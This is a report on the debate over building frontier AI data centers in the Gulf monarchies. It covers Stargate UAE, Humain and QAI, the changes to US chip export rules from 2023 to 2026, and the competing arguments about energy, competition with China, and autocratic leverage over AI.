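# The debate over building frontier AI training capacity in autocratic states

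## What is being built in the Gulf, and under what rules

The debate over building frontier AI training capacity in autocratic states is about where the largest AI data centers should be built and which governments should have power over the sites. Since May 2025 the United States has agreed to let American companies and local partners build very large data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and to sell those countries advanced chips that it had previously mostly withheld. None of the three is a democracy. Supporters argue that Gulf energy and money speed up AI aligned with the United States and keep Chinese suppliers out of the region. Opponents argue that the sites give autocratic governments leverage over the technology and a path to their own frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level of their time.

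### Training, inference and gigawatts

Each AI model in dispute consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that produces them. The developer's software gives the model text, measures how far its prediction of the next word was from the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely.

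Inference means running a finished model, either for paying users or for a lab's own research. Policy documents tend to overstate how separate it is from training. The same chips can do both, and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to make a great many attempts before there is anything to learn from.

The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A company that serves a model from a data center in Abu Dhabi has to load its weights onto machines there, so even a site that does no training can hold the most valuable target for theft.

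Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training. A hundred thousand H100s running at a third of that speed for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a server holding 72 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or a little under 2 kilowatts per chip (*Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, The Times of Israel). At that rate, 200 megawatts (MW) can power about 100,000 chips, and a gigawatt (GW, 1,000 MW) about half a million. Training works better with the chips in one place, because all the chips in a run have to exchange their adjustments to the weights repeatedly. Developers therefore link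 them with very fast connections into a cluster, a group of chips that can work on one task. Inference can be spread across sites because a single request needs only a few machines, though large sites are convenient for that too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that if past growth continued, the largest training run two years later could use chips equivalent to around 2.5 million H100s.

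### Why the host states count as autocratic

In this report, an autocratic state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all clearly meet this definition. In the UAE, seven hereditary rulers choose the president from among themselves. The Federal National Council only advises, and voters selected by the government elect half its members. The Saudi king appoints his ministers and his consultative council, and the country holds no national elections. Qataris elected two-thirds of their Shura Council once, in 2021, and voted in a 2024 referendum to end those elections.

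The two best-known indexes of freedom and democracy both put Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia in their lowest category. Freedom House, a Washington research organization, scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties. The 2025 edition of its *Freedom in the World* gave Qatar 25, the UAE 18 and Saudi Arabia 9, and rated all three "Not Free". The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg sorts countries into four types of regime, chiefly by the quality of their elections. Its 2025 report classed all three as closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the head of government or the legislature.

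### The UAE-US AI Campus

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its launch on May 15, 2025. The American announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), described a 1 GW data center within a planned 5 GW campus, the largest such deployment outside the United States. The 1 GW data center is called Stargate UAE, after Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build data centers in the United States. At full size, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's present demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

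G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026). Much of the later argument about leverage depends on how much it matters that G42 is a company he controls rather than a government ministry.

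Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE. Nvidia supplies the chips, and SoftBank and the networking company Cisco are also partners. At the launch, the partners named OpenAI and Oracle as operators. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI presented the deal as the first under OpenAI for Countries, its program for helping governments build national AI capacity in coordination with Washington, and paired it with Emirati investment in the American Stargate sites. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, as Reuters reported.

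Only this first gigawatt has reached construction. G42's Talal Al Kaissi told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* that the company was in "deep discussions" about the remaining 4 GW with other American hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers. Zanon found in late October 2026 that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Emirati officials had begun to rework them after Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf in March, and four of the six expected the single campus to become a network of sites across the country. Reuters could not establish how close a new master plan was or how it would affect costs and dates. G42 did not quite deny the report, replying that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's specifics under continuous review.

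### How far the first phase has got

Accounts conflict on the size of the first phase and on whether it is running. Most put the size at 200 MW, the figure OpenAI gave at the launch and G42 repeated in October 2025 (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised that the 200 MW would be ready by the third quarter of 2026 and said more than 5,000 workers were on site (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025).

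The 500 MW figure comes from Zawya (2026), a business news service, which reported during a visit by Mr Al Mubarak to Washington that a first phase of that size was on track to start before the end of the year. The article does not explain why this differs from the figure he had given, and it misdates Trump's 2025 visit to the UAE to 2026, so its details deserve some caution. The 500 MW may include buildings for other tenants of the campus, but no other public reporting supports that reading, and 200 MW is the better figure.

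The third quarter ended without an announcement that the phase was live. In September Reuters still described the 200 MW as due that year, and a month later Zanon called progress unclear. An executive of a state AI company told El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that work had never stopped during the war, and the newspaper described the phase as almost finished. Epoch AI, which works from satellite images and company disclosures, listed the site as "under construction" in its November 23, 2026 update. An undated Epoch AI image caption records two partly built halls, no clear sign of more, and no computing power in operation. In Gulf News' *Pioneering AI*, a feature for the UAE's national day on December 2, Al Kaissi, who now also heads G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, described the country's AI achievements at length without claiming that the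 cluster was running. That omission is some evidence that it was not, since an operating Stargate would have been the obvious thing to mention.

As of early December 2026, the 200 MW first phase is well advanced. The date Mr Al Mubarak gave for it has passed, but no public evidence shows that it is running. An announcement before the end of the year would not be surprising.

G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years. Epoch AI projects that it will be finished sooner, in the first quarter of 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion and with computing power equal to about 2 million H100s. OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas, already runs at 824 MW with the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The Emirati cluster would have nearly twice the computing power while using a fifth more electricity, presumably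 because Epoch expects it to use newer, more efficient chips.

### Humain and QAI

Saudi Arabia is building AI data centers through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain says it aims for about 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034, which would exceed the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. The campus it is now building is much smaller than Stargate UAE and will open later. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reported in 2026 that Humain and the developer DataVolt had 100 MW under construction, out of 360 MW planned, at Neom on the Red Sea coast. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, had signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that 100 MW, in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Humain also has a program with Nvidia for up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips.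 It starts with about 6,000 Blackwell chips in late 2026 and then moves to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the company aims to be a "full-stack" business, from data centers to models and applications, for customers around the world.

Qatar's company, QAI, is also state-owned. It is relevant here mainly because of the chip allotment of November 2026. The American announcement of that allotment named no sites. If Qatar used all 300,000 allotted chips, at the power draw TrendForce estimated for the GB300, it would need close to 600 MW, more than Humain has announced at Neom but well short of what Abu Dhabi plans.

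### The export rules, from 2023 to 2026

What the Gulf can build depends on US export controls on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS first restricted sales to China in 2022. In October 2023 it extended the license requirement to several dozen other countries already on its lists of concern, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which were listed over missile technology. Officials could still approve individual orders, though the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the result as a prohibition on major exports to the Gulf, out of fear that the chips would end up in China.

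In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies, and limited the share of their computing power that American cloud companies could place in any one country. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before both the compliance deadline and the launch in Abu Dhabi. The worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS declined to enforce it except toward certain groups of countries, one of which included the Gulf states. The end of the Diffusion Rule therefore did not by itself lift the license requirement for chips going to G42 or Humain.

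In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. By TrendForce's estimate, that many chips would draw about 70 MW, roughly a third of the power that the first phase of Stargate UAE needs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further for the UAE with a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the American military campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. It also said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centers. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, as the export-control statute allows.

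The legal text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moves the UAE out of two groups of countries of concern and into a favored one. The license requirement for AI chips nevertheless remains in force for the UAE, except where the consignee and every end user appear on a new list. That list, Supplement No. 8, has three parts:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. They may receive AI chips without a license, and a range of other controlled goods, military items among them, under a license exception. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not share in this approval.
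- **G42 and Core42**, which may receive AI chips without a license but do not get the wider exception.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They get both. Anthropic, another leading American developer, is not on the list.

The rule does not limit how many chips any listed company may import. A limit may exist elsewhere, since Epoch AI notes reports of export agreements under which G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licenses, have no stated role in that decision. BIS also announced that it would look favorably on license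 applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. The general prohibitions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply to every company on the list.

G42's place on it is temporary. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives the deadline as April 10, 2027, but the published rule gives April 6 in both places where the date occurs.

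The rule's preamble and its regulatory text set slightly different conditions. In the explanatory preamble, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. In the regulation itself, a note to the list makes the approval of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention becoming American, and the rule does not define what would make an Abu Dhabi group a US company, whether a new place of incorporation, American shareholders, or American control. The companies still have an incentive to change, but under the note's wording BIS could let the approval lapse even if G42 had reorganized itself, or extend it if G42 had not.

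A lapse would not necessarily stop chips from reaching Stargate UAE, because the approvals of OpenAI and Oracle have no end date. However, they or another approved company would have to be the consignee and the only end users. If Epoch is right that G42 owns the chips, the partners would therefore have to rearrange the deal or G42 would have to obtain licenses. The rule does not provide for recovering chips that G42 has already received.

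Qatar followed on November 23, 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize the sale of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the department now uses in place of "AI".) Up to 100,000 chips are for QAI and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The Wall Street Journal described these data centers as "owned" by American companies, but Commerce's word, "operated", is looser because an American company can operate a building that belongs to a Qatari fund.

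The department says the deal sets strict requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and that BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement gives no details, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strict the requirements are. The UAE has a standing list of recipients who need no license, with no published limit on quantity, whereas Commerce has promised to approve a fixed quantity for Qatar, divided in advance. Qatar's total is still more than eight times what either G42 or Humain received a year earlier.

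### Four positions

The Trump administration, OpenAI and other supporters argue that Gulf energy and capital let American companies build faster than they could at home, and that a region running on American chips will not run on Chinese ones. Opponents argue that the clusters that train and run the most capable models should be in democracies, out of reach of governments that could seize them, copy the models' weights or threaten to do either. Some analysts take a middle position and would allow the sites if Washington caps their share of the world's computing power, keeps the largest training runs in the United States and enforces strict security. The Gulf governments want to be producers of AI in their own right. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described this ambition to a Dubai conference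 in October 2026 as the chance to export intelligence rather than energy.

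## The case for building there: energy, capital and American technology

Peng Xiao's hope of exporting intelligence suits the American supporters of the Gulf sites, so long as the intelligence runs on American chips. The Trump administration made that condition official policy on July 23, 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan and the president signed an order on exporting the American AI "stack". A stack is the set of layers that an AI service depends on, from chips at the bottom, through data centers, cloud software and models, to the applications people use. In the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump said the United States must lead in frontier AI and also ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide".

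The order created an American AI Exports Program in the Commerce Department. Groups of companies propose complete packages and name the regions where they want to sell them. A package covers hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). Once Commerce has chosen a package, the State Department and government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank help close deals that meet American security requirements, according to the Action Plan as described in *Promoting the Stack*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

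Bundling matters because a customer who buys only chips can run anything on them, including Chinese models. Packages chosen for the program must still comply with export controls. The Gulf deals began two months before the order and depend on BIS approvals, so the strategy explains why Washington wants them but gives them no legal basis.

### The argument in five steps

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defended the Gulf deals in May 2025 by asking whether China wished it had made them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued the same month that export controls on China had failed because they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. OpenAI described its program for governments as a way to spread AI built on democratic principles, in competition with authoritarian AI. Nvidia and OpenAI both stand to earn a great deal from the sites.

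The fullest version comes from Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, argued for a joint AI stack across the six Gulf monarchies, built with American technology. He also advises clients on technology and energy at the consultancy McLarty Associates, and the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, paid for the report. Set out in order, the supporters' case runs:

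1. The country whose companies command the most computing power will lead in AI.
2. Shortages of power and money limit how much those companies can build in the United States.
3. The Gulf states have both energy and capital, and are willing to build quickly.
4. Countries that cannot get American technology will buy Chinese technology instead.
5. Whoever supplies the technology sets its standards and keeps a hold on the buyer.

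The supporters conclude that the United States should build very large sites in the Gulf and sell advanced chips to the governments there.

This list combines two arguments. One is about speed and supports sites that American companies use themselves. The other is about keeping China out and supports selling chips to Gulf companies even if no American developer ever runs a model on them. Both apply to the Qatar deal. The chips for American-operated data centers could speed up American AI, while QAI's share mainly keeps a customer from buying elsewhere. An objection to one argument may therefore not apply to the other.

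### Building faster

The argument about speed works only if the Gulf sites add to American developers' computing power rather than move it abroad. They add to it if Nvidia can make more chips than American power grids can run. If chips are scarce, however, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for Texas. Soliman mentions both bottlenecks but does not say which limits developers first.

He forecasts that the Gulf could take 5 to 10 percent of the AI chips installed worldwide over the next decade. Those chips would be a useful addition if American companies used most of them, but they would decide a race only if it were already very close.

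The limits on building in the United States are partly political. A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (September 2026). A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center put opposition at 61 percent, up from 49 percent four months earlier. Grid connections and transformers are also slow to arrive. These delays support the case for building in the Gulf only if a site there, which would still need its own power plants, would open sooner than one in the United States.

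According to Soliman, the six Gulf monarchies hold 21 percent of the world's natural gas reserves, 33 percent of its crude oil reserves, and four of its ten largest sovereign wealth funds. However, the gas has to be turned into electricity before it can power chips. The six countries generated about 756 terawatt-hours in 2023, and a 5 GW campus running all year would use about 44, or nearly 6 percent of that. Supporters of building there therefore need to show that the Gulf can add power stations faster than the United States can.

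Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin write in *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that looser regulation is one reason to expect that the Gulf can build faster.

Capital is a weaker reason to build there, because a sovereign wealth fund can pay for a data center in Ohio as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has promised to invest in both the United States and its own country. Only the energy, and the permission to use it quickly, require the sites to be in the Gulf.

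### Would China fill the gap?

The argument about China would apply even if the US had no power shortages. Soliman (2025), in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, warned that turning away willing partners because they are autocracies "risks creating a vacuum that China will be quick to fill". This risk justifies the deals only if Chinese suppliers can deliver something close to what the Gulf would lose, and soon enough to matter.

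In 2025 Chinese chipmakers could not have replaced American suppliers in the Gulf. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 advanced chips that year, and that most or all would stay in China. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performed about a third as many operations per second as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On those figures, Huawei's entire output was equivalent to roughly 65,000 Blackwells, slightly fewer than the 70,000 that the US government authorized for G42 and Humain together in November. Other estimates of Huawei's production were higher, but Chinese buyers had priority for those chips too.

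Soliman concedes much of this. He puts Huawei two to three years behind and writes that China cannot yet make and deploy advanced chips overseas at gigawatt scale. His main example of Chinese expansion is Malaysia, which the country's national news agency described as the first outside China to deploy Huawei's Ascend servers at a national level. The office of the deputy minister who announced the project withdrew her remarks about Huawei a day later, which weakens the example. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand older chips but had not yet made any sales.

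The evidence from 2026 is less direct. On November 16, BIS issued a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers now need a license if a data center anywhere will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Chinese companies would have less reason to rent abroad if Huawei could meet their needs at home, so the practice suggests that Huawei had few chips to spare for the Gulf. Some of these companies may prefer Nvidia's software, though, so this is weaker evidence than production figures would be.

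Trump went further than any of these sources. He said on November 20 that China makes great chips but that the United States is "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). If the lead were that long, Huawei could not replace American suppliers in the Gulf for years, and the warning about a vacuum would be much weaker.

Chinese technology is much better established in the other layers of the stack. Mobile networks across the Gulf use Huawei equipment, Huawei opened a group of cloud data centers in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba's cloud division opened its second data center in Dubai in 2025. Chinese models are even easier to obtain, because their developers publish the weights of many of them. G42 had already given up Chinese hardware under American pressure when it and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning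 model built on Alibaba's Qwen, in September 2025. Approving more Nvidia chips does little to displace Chinese models, because they run well on those chips.

The claim that China will supply whatever the United States withholds was mostly wrong about large clusters of advanced chips in 2025, and probably in 2026. A Gulf government that Washington refused would have had to accept a much smaller or later site. The claim may become true as Huawei's output grows. It already holds for networks, cloud services and open models, where Chinese companies were selling before the dispute over chips began.

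### Standards and the hold on the buyer

Supporters reasonably reply that the United States should win customers before China is ready to compete. Soliman describes China's present weakness as a window in which the United States can lock the Gulf into American technology. Nvidia's CUDA software helps with this, because developers who have written programs for it face real costs if they switch. There are also customers to win beyond the Gulf. CSIS points to a UAE commitment of $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services in Africa, and a similar deal led by G42 in Vietnam.

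The reply works only if Gulf buyers are free to turn to China should Washington refuse them, but cannot easily leave once they have bought American technology. These can both be true if switching is easy before the first big purchase and hard after it. In that case, Washington's bargaining position is strongest now, while nobody else can supply a gigawatt of chips. That is as much a reason to attach strict terms to the chips as to sell them.

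The evidence is stronger that buyers will make concessions to obtain American chips than that the supplier keeps its influence after delivery. G42 moved away from Chinese suppliers while it was still waiting for American chips. The UAE joined Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on the security of AI supply chains, in January 2026, and in November it was one of nine partners that promised to protect sensitive AI technology, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Chips already delivered keep working, so the supplier's influence then depends on the buyer's need for software support, repairs and the next generation of chips.

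Setting standards is harder than supplying equipment. CSIS gives the example of TAMM, a platform for government services such as healthcare and license renewals that G42, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in Abu Dhabi in late 2024. Two of the three companies are American, but the Emirati authorities decide what the system is for and which rules govern it. Exports can spread American technical standards, such as which chips and software developers build for, but they do not bring rules about what governments may do with AI.

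### Offshoring and the tax threat

The administration has never fully agreed on the policy. When Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, American newspapers reported that some of his officials wanted to slow the deals. They feared that chips would leak to China and the United States would be offshoring an industry it had just resolved to keep. The Action Plan did not settle the disagreement, since it calls for both more data centers at home and American technology abroad.

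The disagreement became public on November 20, 2026, at Trump's White House press conference after a summit in China. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said, then added that they could, but he would put "a tremendous tax" on them. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he had not yet told his own staff. Trump's only example was a project in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment in September.

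Trump's reason was that "China will take all of them", but he did not explain how. Supporters Sacks and Soliman expect China to gain wherever American companies stay away, whereas Trump suggested that it would gain wherever they build. His worry has some basis, because Chinese companies have been renting American chips in foreign data centers. But a ban on foreign sites is a blunt remedy, and BIS had already adopted a narrower one four days earlier, the November 16 rule on remote access.

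Domestic politics probably mattered at least as much. Anger over data centers had helped Democrats win Congress that month, and voters had backed limits on them in 52 of 53 ballot measures, according to Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. The tax Trump threatened would make it harder to build abroad while voters were also restricting construction at home. He told communities to accept the data centers and bargain for a share of the money. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* quoted him as saying, "We want them to build it here."

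Little has come of Trump's proposed tax so far. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) found that the White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but that none of its releases that day set out a policy. Only Congress can impose a federal tax, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it for one or try to use powers he already has. The next two announcements supported building abroad. On November 23, Commerce announced the Qatar deal, including its American-operated data centers. A week later, Nvidia said its partners planned to install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, The Wall Street Journal reported.

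Taken literally, "other countries" includes the Gulf, and Trump announced no exemption. The Qatar approval is strong evidence that his administration does not intend to carry out the threat there, at least for now. But investors cannot be sure, and *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), in the trade publication MEED, counted the remark as an added risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

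A tax on companies that build abroad would also favor Gulf data center owners over American ones. OpenAI might owe nothing at Stargate UAE, where it is probably only G42's tenant, while American companies that built their own data centers in Qatar would pay the full tax. The head of Strataphy, a Saudi company that cools data centers, told The National that restrictions on American infrastructure providers would be "fantastic news for us", though he did not expect them to go that far.

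## The case against: keeping frontier AI in democracies

Opponents of the Gulf sites would like American companies to build in places such as Finland, the country Trump singled out. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), published in Foreign Policy days before the president's Gulf tour in May 2025, recommended Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as far more reliable sources of energy than the Gulf. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy are fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They worry about American industry moving abroad, but their main objection is to who governs the Gulf.

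The other leading voice is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic's rival OpenAI is the intended user of Stargate UAE. The dispute in Washington does not follow party lines. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, described the Gulf deals as setting technology executives against China hawks in both parties.

None of these writers wants to ban the sites outright. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let American companies build some data centers with partners such as G42, but not their largest and most advanced ones. Opponents make four independent arguments: that the sites could shift power toward unelected rulers, that the host state gains leverage over the companies that build there, that exporting chips leaves fewer for American developers, and that one company's move pushes its rivals to follow.

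### Power and the vote

The argument about power has four premises:

1. AI will soon be the main source of a country's military and economic strength.
2. A ruler with enough AI will no longer depend on other people to enforce his orders.
3. A government with a very large data center on its territory can take control of it.
4. Elected governments are less likely to abuse such power, because courts, legislatures and voters can restrain them.

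Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), imagines a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million on military strategy and another ten million on weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Autocrats would have a further advantage from AI. They now need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people will be, as Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Automated weapons and surveillance would remove those limits. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, in the Carnegie paper *The Compute Coalition* (2026), add that autocrats have had to tolerate skilled workers who may demand rights and armies that may become rivals. AI could make both less necessary.

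Amodei ranks the dangers by severity: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centers, and then AI companies. He ranks states like those in the Gulf below democracies because they have no companies that build frontier models. Their governments could seize a data center and use the models on it, but he says this would not let them advance the frontier.

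That reassurance is hard to reconcile with his warning in the same essay that each generation of AI can help design the next. If so, a government with a frontier model and enough chips could use the model to do some of the research that its own engineers cannot, which would make a seized cluster more dangerous than he allows.

In a footnote, he accepts that large data centers in such countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and he sees little risk unless they are very large. But he writes that "on balance, I think caution is warranted" about putting very large ones where institutional safeguards and the rule of law are weaker. Stargate UAE, at 1 GW, presumably counts as very large. He is much harsher about selling chips to China, which he compares to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

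Phillips-Robins and colleagues also fear accidents. They argue that authoritarian governments suppress bad news, and that this contributed to the Chernobyl disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea. The argument applies more to models that Gulf companies develop themselves than to an American model running in Abu Dhabi, because the American developer would usually learn of a failure without the government's help.

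Democracies misuse AI too, an objection Amodei raises himself. AI tools need so few operators that officials could bypass the safeguards that stop an army or an intelligence service from turning on its own people. He thinks some of those safeguards are already eroding. The Information reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which cut the company off from military work, after a dispute over using its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Supporters of keeping frontier AI in democracies can point out that Anthropic opposed its government openly and promised to fight the decision in court. A company that refused a similar demand in Abu Dhabi could not count on an independent judge or an elected opposition. These protections are a good reason to prefer democracies, but they do not guarantee that a data center there will be safe.

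### A coalition of democracies

Democracies need enough chips, electricity and money between them to lead in AI. Amodei proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit less aligned countries that accept its standards.

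The UAE could therefore join one day, but the terms would be demanding. Amodei wants members to have safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, which include a ban on fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement and a right for anyone facing adverse government action to use AI as capable as the government's. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite Emirati spying on American citizens as a reason to distrust the UAE.

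Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a loose network without formal membership. They suggest that export rules could favor participating countries and cite the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule as one model, though they would rather negotiate such a rule with allies than impose it. The Diffusion Rule is an awkward model because it capped India's access to chips along with the Gulf's, and the coalition needs India's electricity. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India, and by the paper's count the democracies generate well more than China only if India is included. The democracies are in a stronger position on capital, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

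The larger difficulty is speed. The Carnegie paper estimates that a typical project took 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. More than a year after the European Union announced its program for very large AI data centers, it had not led to any construction. Finland and Canada look better, and both would offer higher returns than the United States if American projects slipped by a year. For now, though, the coalition's computing power is overwhelmingly in the United States, which had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025. The European Union had less than 5 percent.

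Critics also object that excluded states will build their own technology. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, agrees with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that export controls spurred China's own industry, and adds that they gave China influence over AI in the Middle East. Amodei agrees that excluded autocracies will eventually make their own chips, and expects controls to delay them by a few years at most. He thinks those years will decide the outcome, and that democracies could use the lead to build powerful AI more carefully.

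That reply is about China, which has a chip industry. The Gulf states have none, although Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that Emirati leaders have encouraged Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build advanced factories there. Delaying the Gulf states is therefore easier than delaying China, at least until Huawei can export chips in volume.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the strategy of seeking a democratic lead. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control AI that surpasses people, so a race to build it has no winner, wherever the data centers are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain relative to autocracies without a faster buildout overall. But their main recommendation is quicker permits and grid connections across the democratic world, which would speed up the overall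 buildout unless something slowed it elsewhere.

### What a host can do to its guest

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that the United States spent half a century trying to free itself from Middle Eastern oil and could now become dependent on Gulf data centers for just as long. Their reasoning would hold even if AI never became a decisive military technology. It assumes that a company cannot move a data center after building it, and that the host government can tax, inspect, regulate or close it. It also assumes that the host's interests sometimes conflict with Washington's, and that losing the site would hurt the United States.

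Opponents argue that the UAE has conflicting interests, noting that China is its largest trading partner outside oil and that the two countries' air forces have trained together in Xinjiang. They also find it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 cut ties with Huawei. That silence is weak evidence, because China may not have cared enough to complain. The UAE has since supported the American campaign against Iran, which counts in its favor as a partner.

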